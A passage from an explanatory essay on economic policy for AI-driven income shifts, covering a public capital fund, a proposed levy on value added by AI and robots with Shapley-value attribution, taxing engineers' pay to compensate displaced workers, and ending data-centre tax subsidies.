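If income moves to capital, a direct response is to give everyone some capital. In the example with the richest tenth, a public fund that owned about 7 percent of all capital and divided its income equally among everyone would undo the whole shift. For every dollar of capital income the fund received, the richest tenth would lose 80 cents and get 10 cents back. In a $33 trillion economy, each person would receive about $3,100 a year.

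The fund's effect depends on how it gets its shares as well as how many it has. If the government borrows money to buy them at the market price, the former owners are no poorer, and people gain only if the shares earn more than the interest on the debt. The redistribution in the example would require owners to hand over their shares without payment. This would have the same effect on incomes as a 7 percent tax on capital income, with the revenue divided equally among everyone.

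Unlike a tax on profits, a fund that owns shares in AI companies can gain from those that are worth a great deal but still make losses. But a government that owns a large part of the AI industry might be slow to regulate it.

#### A tax on what AI produces

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying for such a fund with a levy on the value that AI and robots add. The rate would rise if a firm replaced staff and fall if it trained them or created new kinds of work. Part of the money would lower payroll taxes, and part would go into the fund. Firms that receive major research grants, public compute or government contracts would also hand over ownership units worth 1 to 5 percent of their equity. Even at 5 percent, these stakes would amount to far less than 7 percent of all capital, so the levy would have to pay for most of a fund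 that large.

Nobody has tried the proposal, and its hardest part is working out what the AI contributed. Suppose a translator earns a firm $60 on a job, or $100 with AI help, while the AI's unchecked work is worth nothing. One method counts the AI's contribution as the $40 the firm would lose without it. Another, the Shapley value, averages what the AI adds on its own ($0) and what it adds to the translator's work ($40), which gives $20. Syed and colleagues allow both methods, but firms would presumably prefer the Shapley value because it would halve their tax in this example.

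#### Taxing the people who gain

In Jackson and Kanik's pay model, a tax on engineers can compensate the workers whom AI replaces. In the example with the 43 percent pay cut, a 37 percent tax on engineers' pay would bring replaceable workers back to their old income, and engineers would still have 45 percent more than before AI. A 50 percent tax would give all three groups the same 15 percent gain. The 37 percent tax could end once output had doubled from its original level, because replaceable workers would then earn their old income without it.

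These taxes do no damage in the model because people in it work the same hours whatever the tax. Real engineers can work less or move abroad, so in practice the taxes would do some damage.

If one company has a monopoly on AI, it charges more and sells less. This slows the replacement of workers and keeps pay more equal, but it reduces total output and sends part of the income to the monopolist. At first, a tax on the monopolist's profit can't compensate replaceable workers, because their losses grow faster than the profit. Later, the profit is large enough to fund all of the compensation. Jackson and Kanik's results therefore support taxing high pay early and AI profits later, whereas most public proposals would tax AI companies first.

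A government could also begin by removing tax breaks. Krugman says the American tax code effectively subsidises data centres, especially since the changes in President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill. Research that Syed and colleagues cite finds that such rules can make it profitable to replace workers even where the machine is no more productive than the worker. The government could end the subsidy without estimating what each AI contributed. But ending it would slow construction, and some of the data centres left unbuilt would have been worth having.
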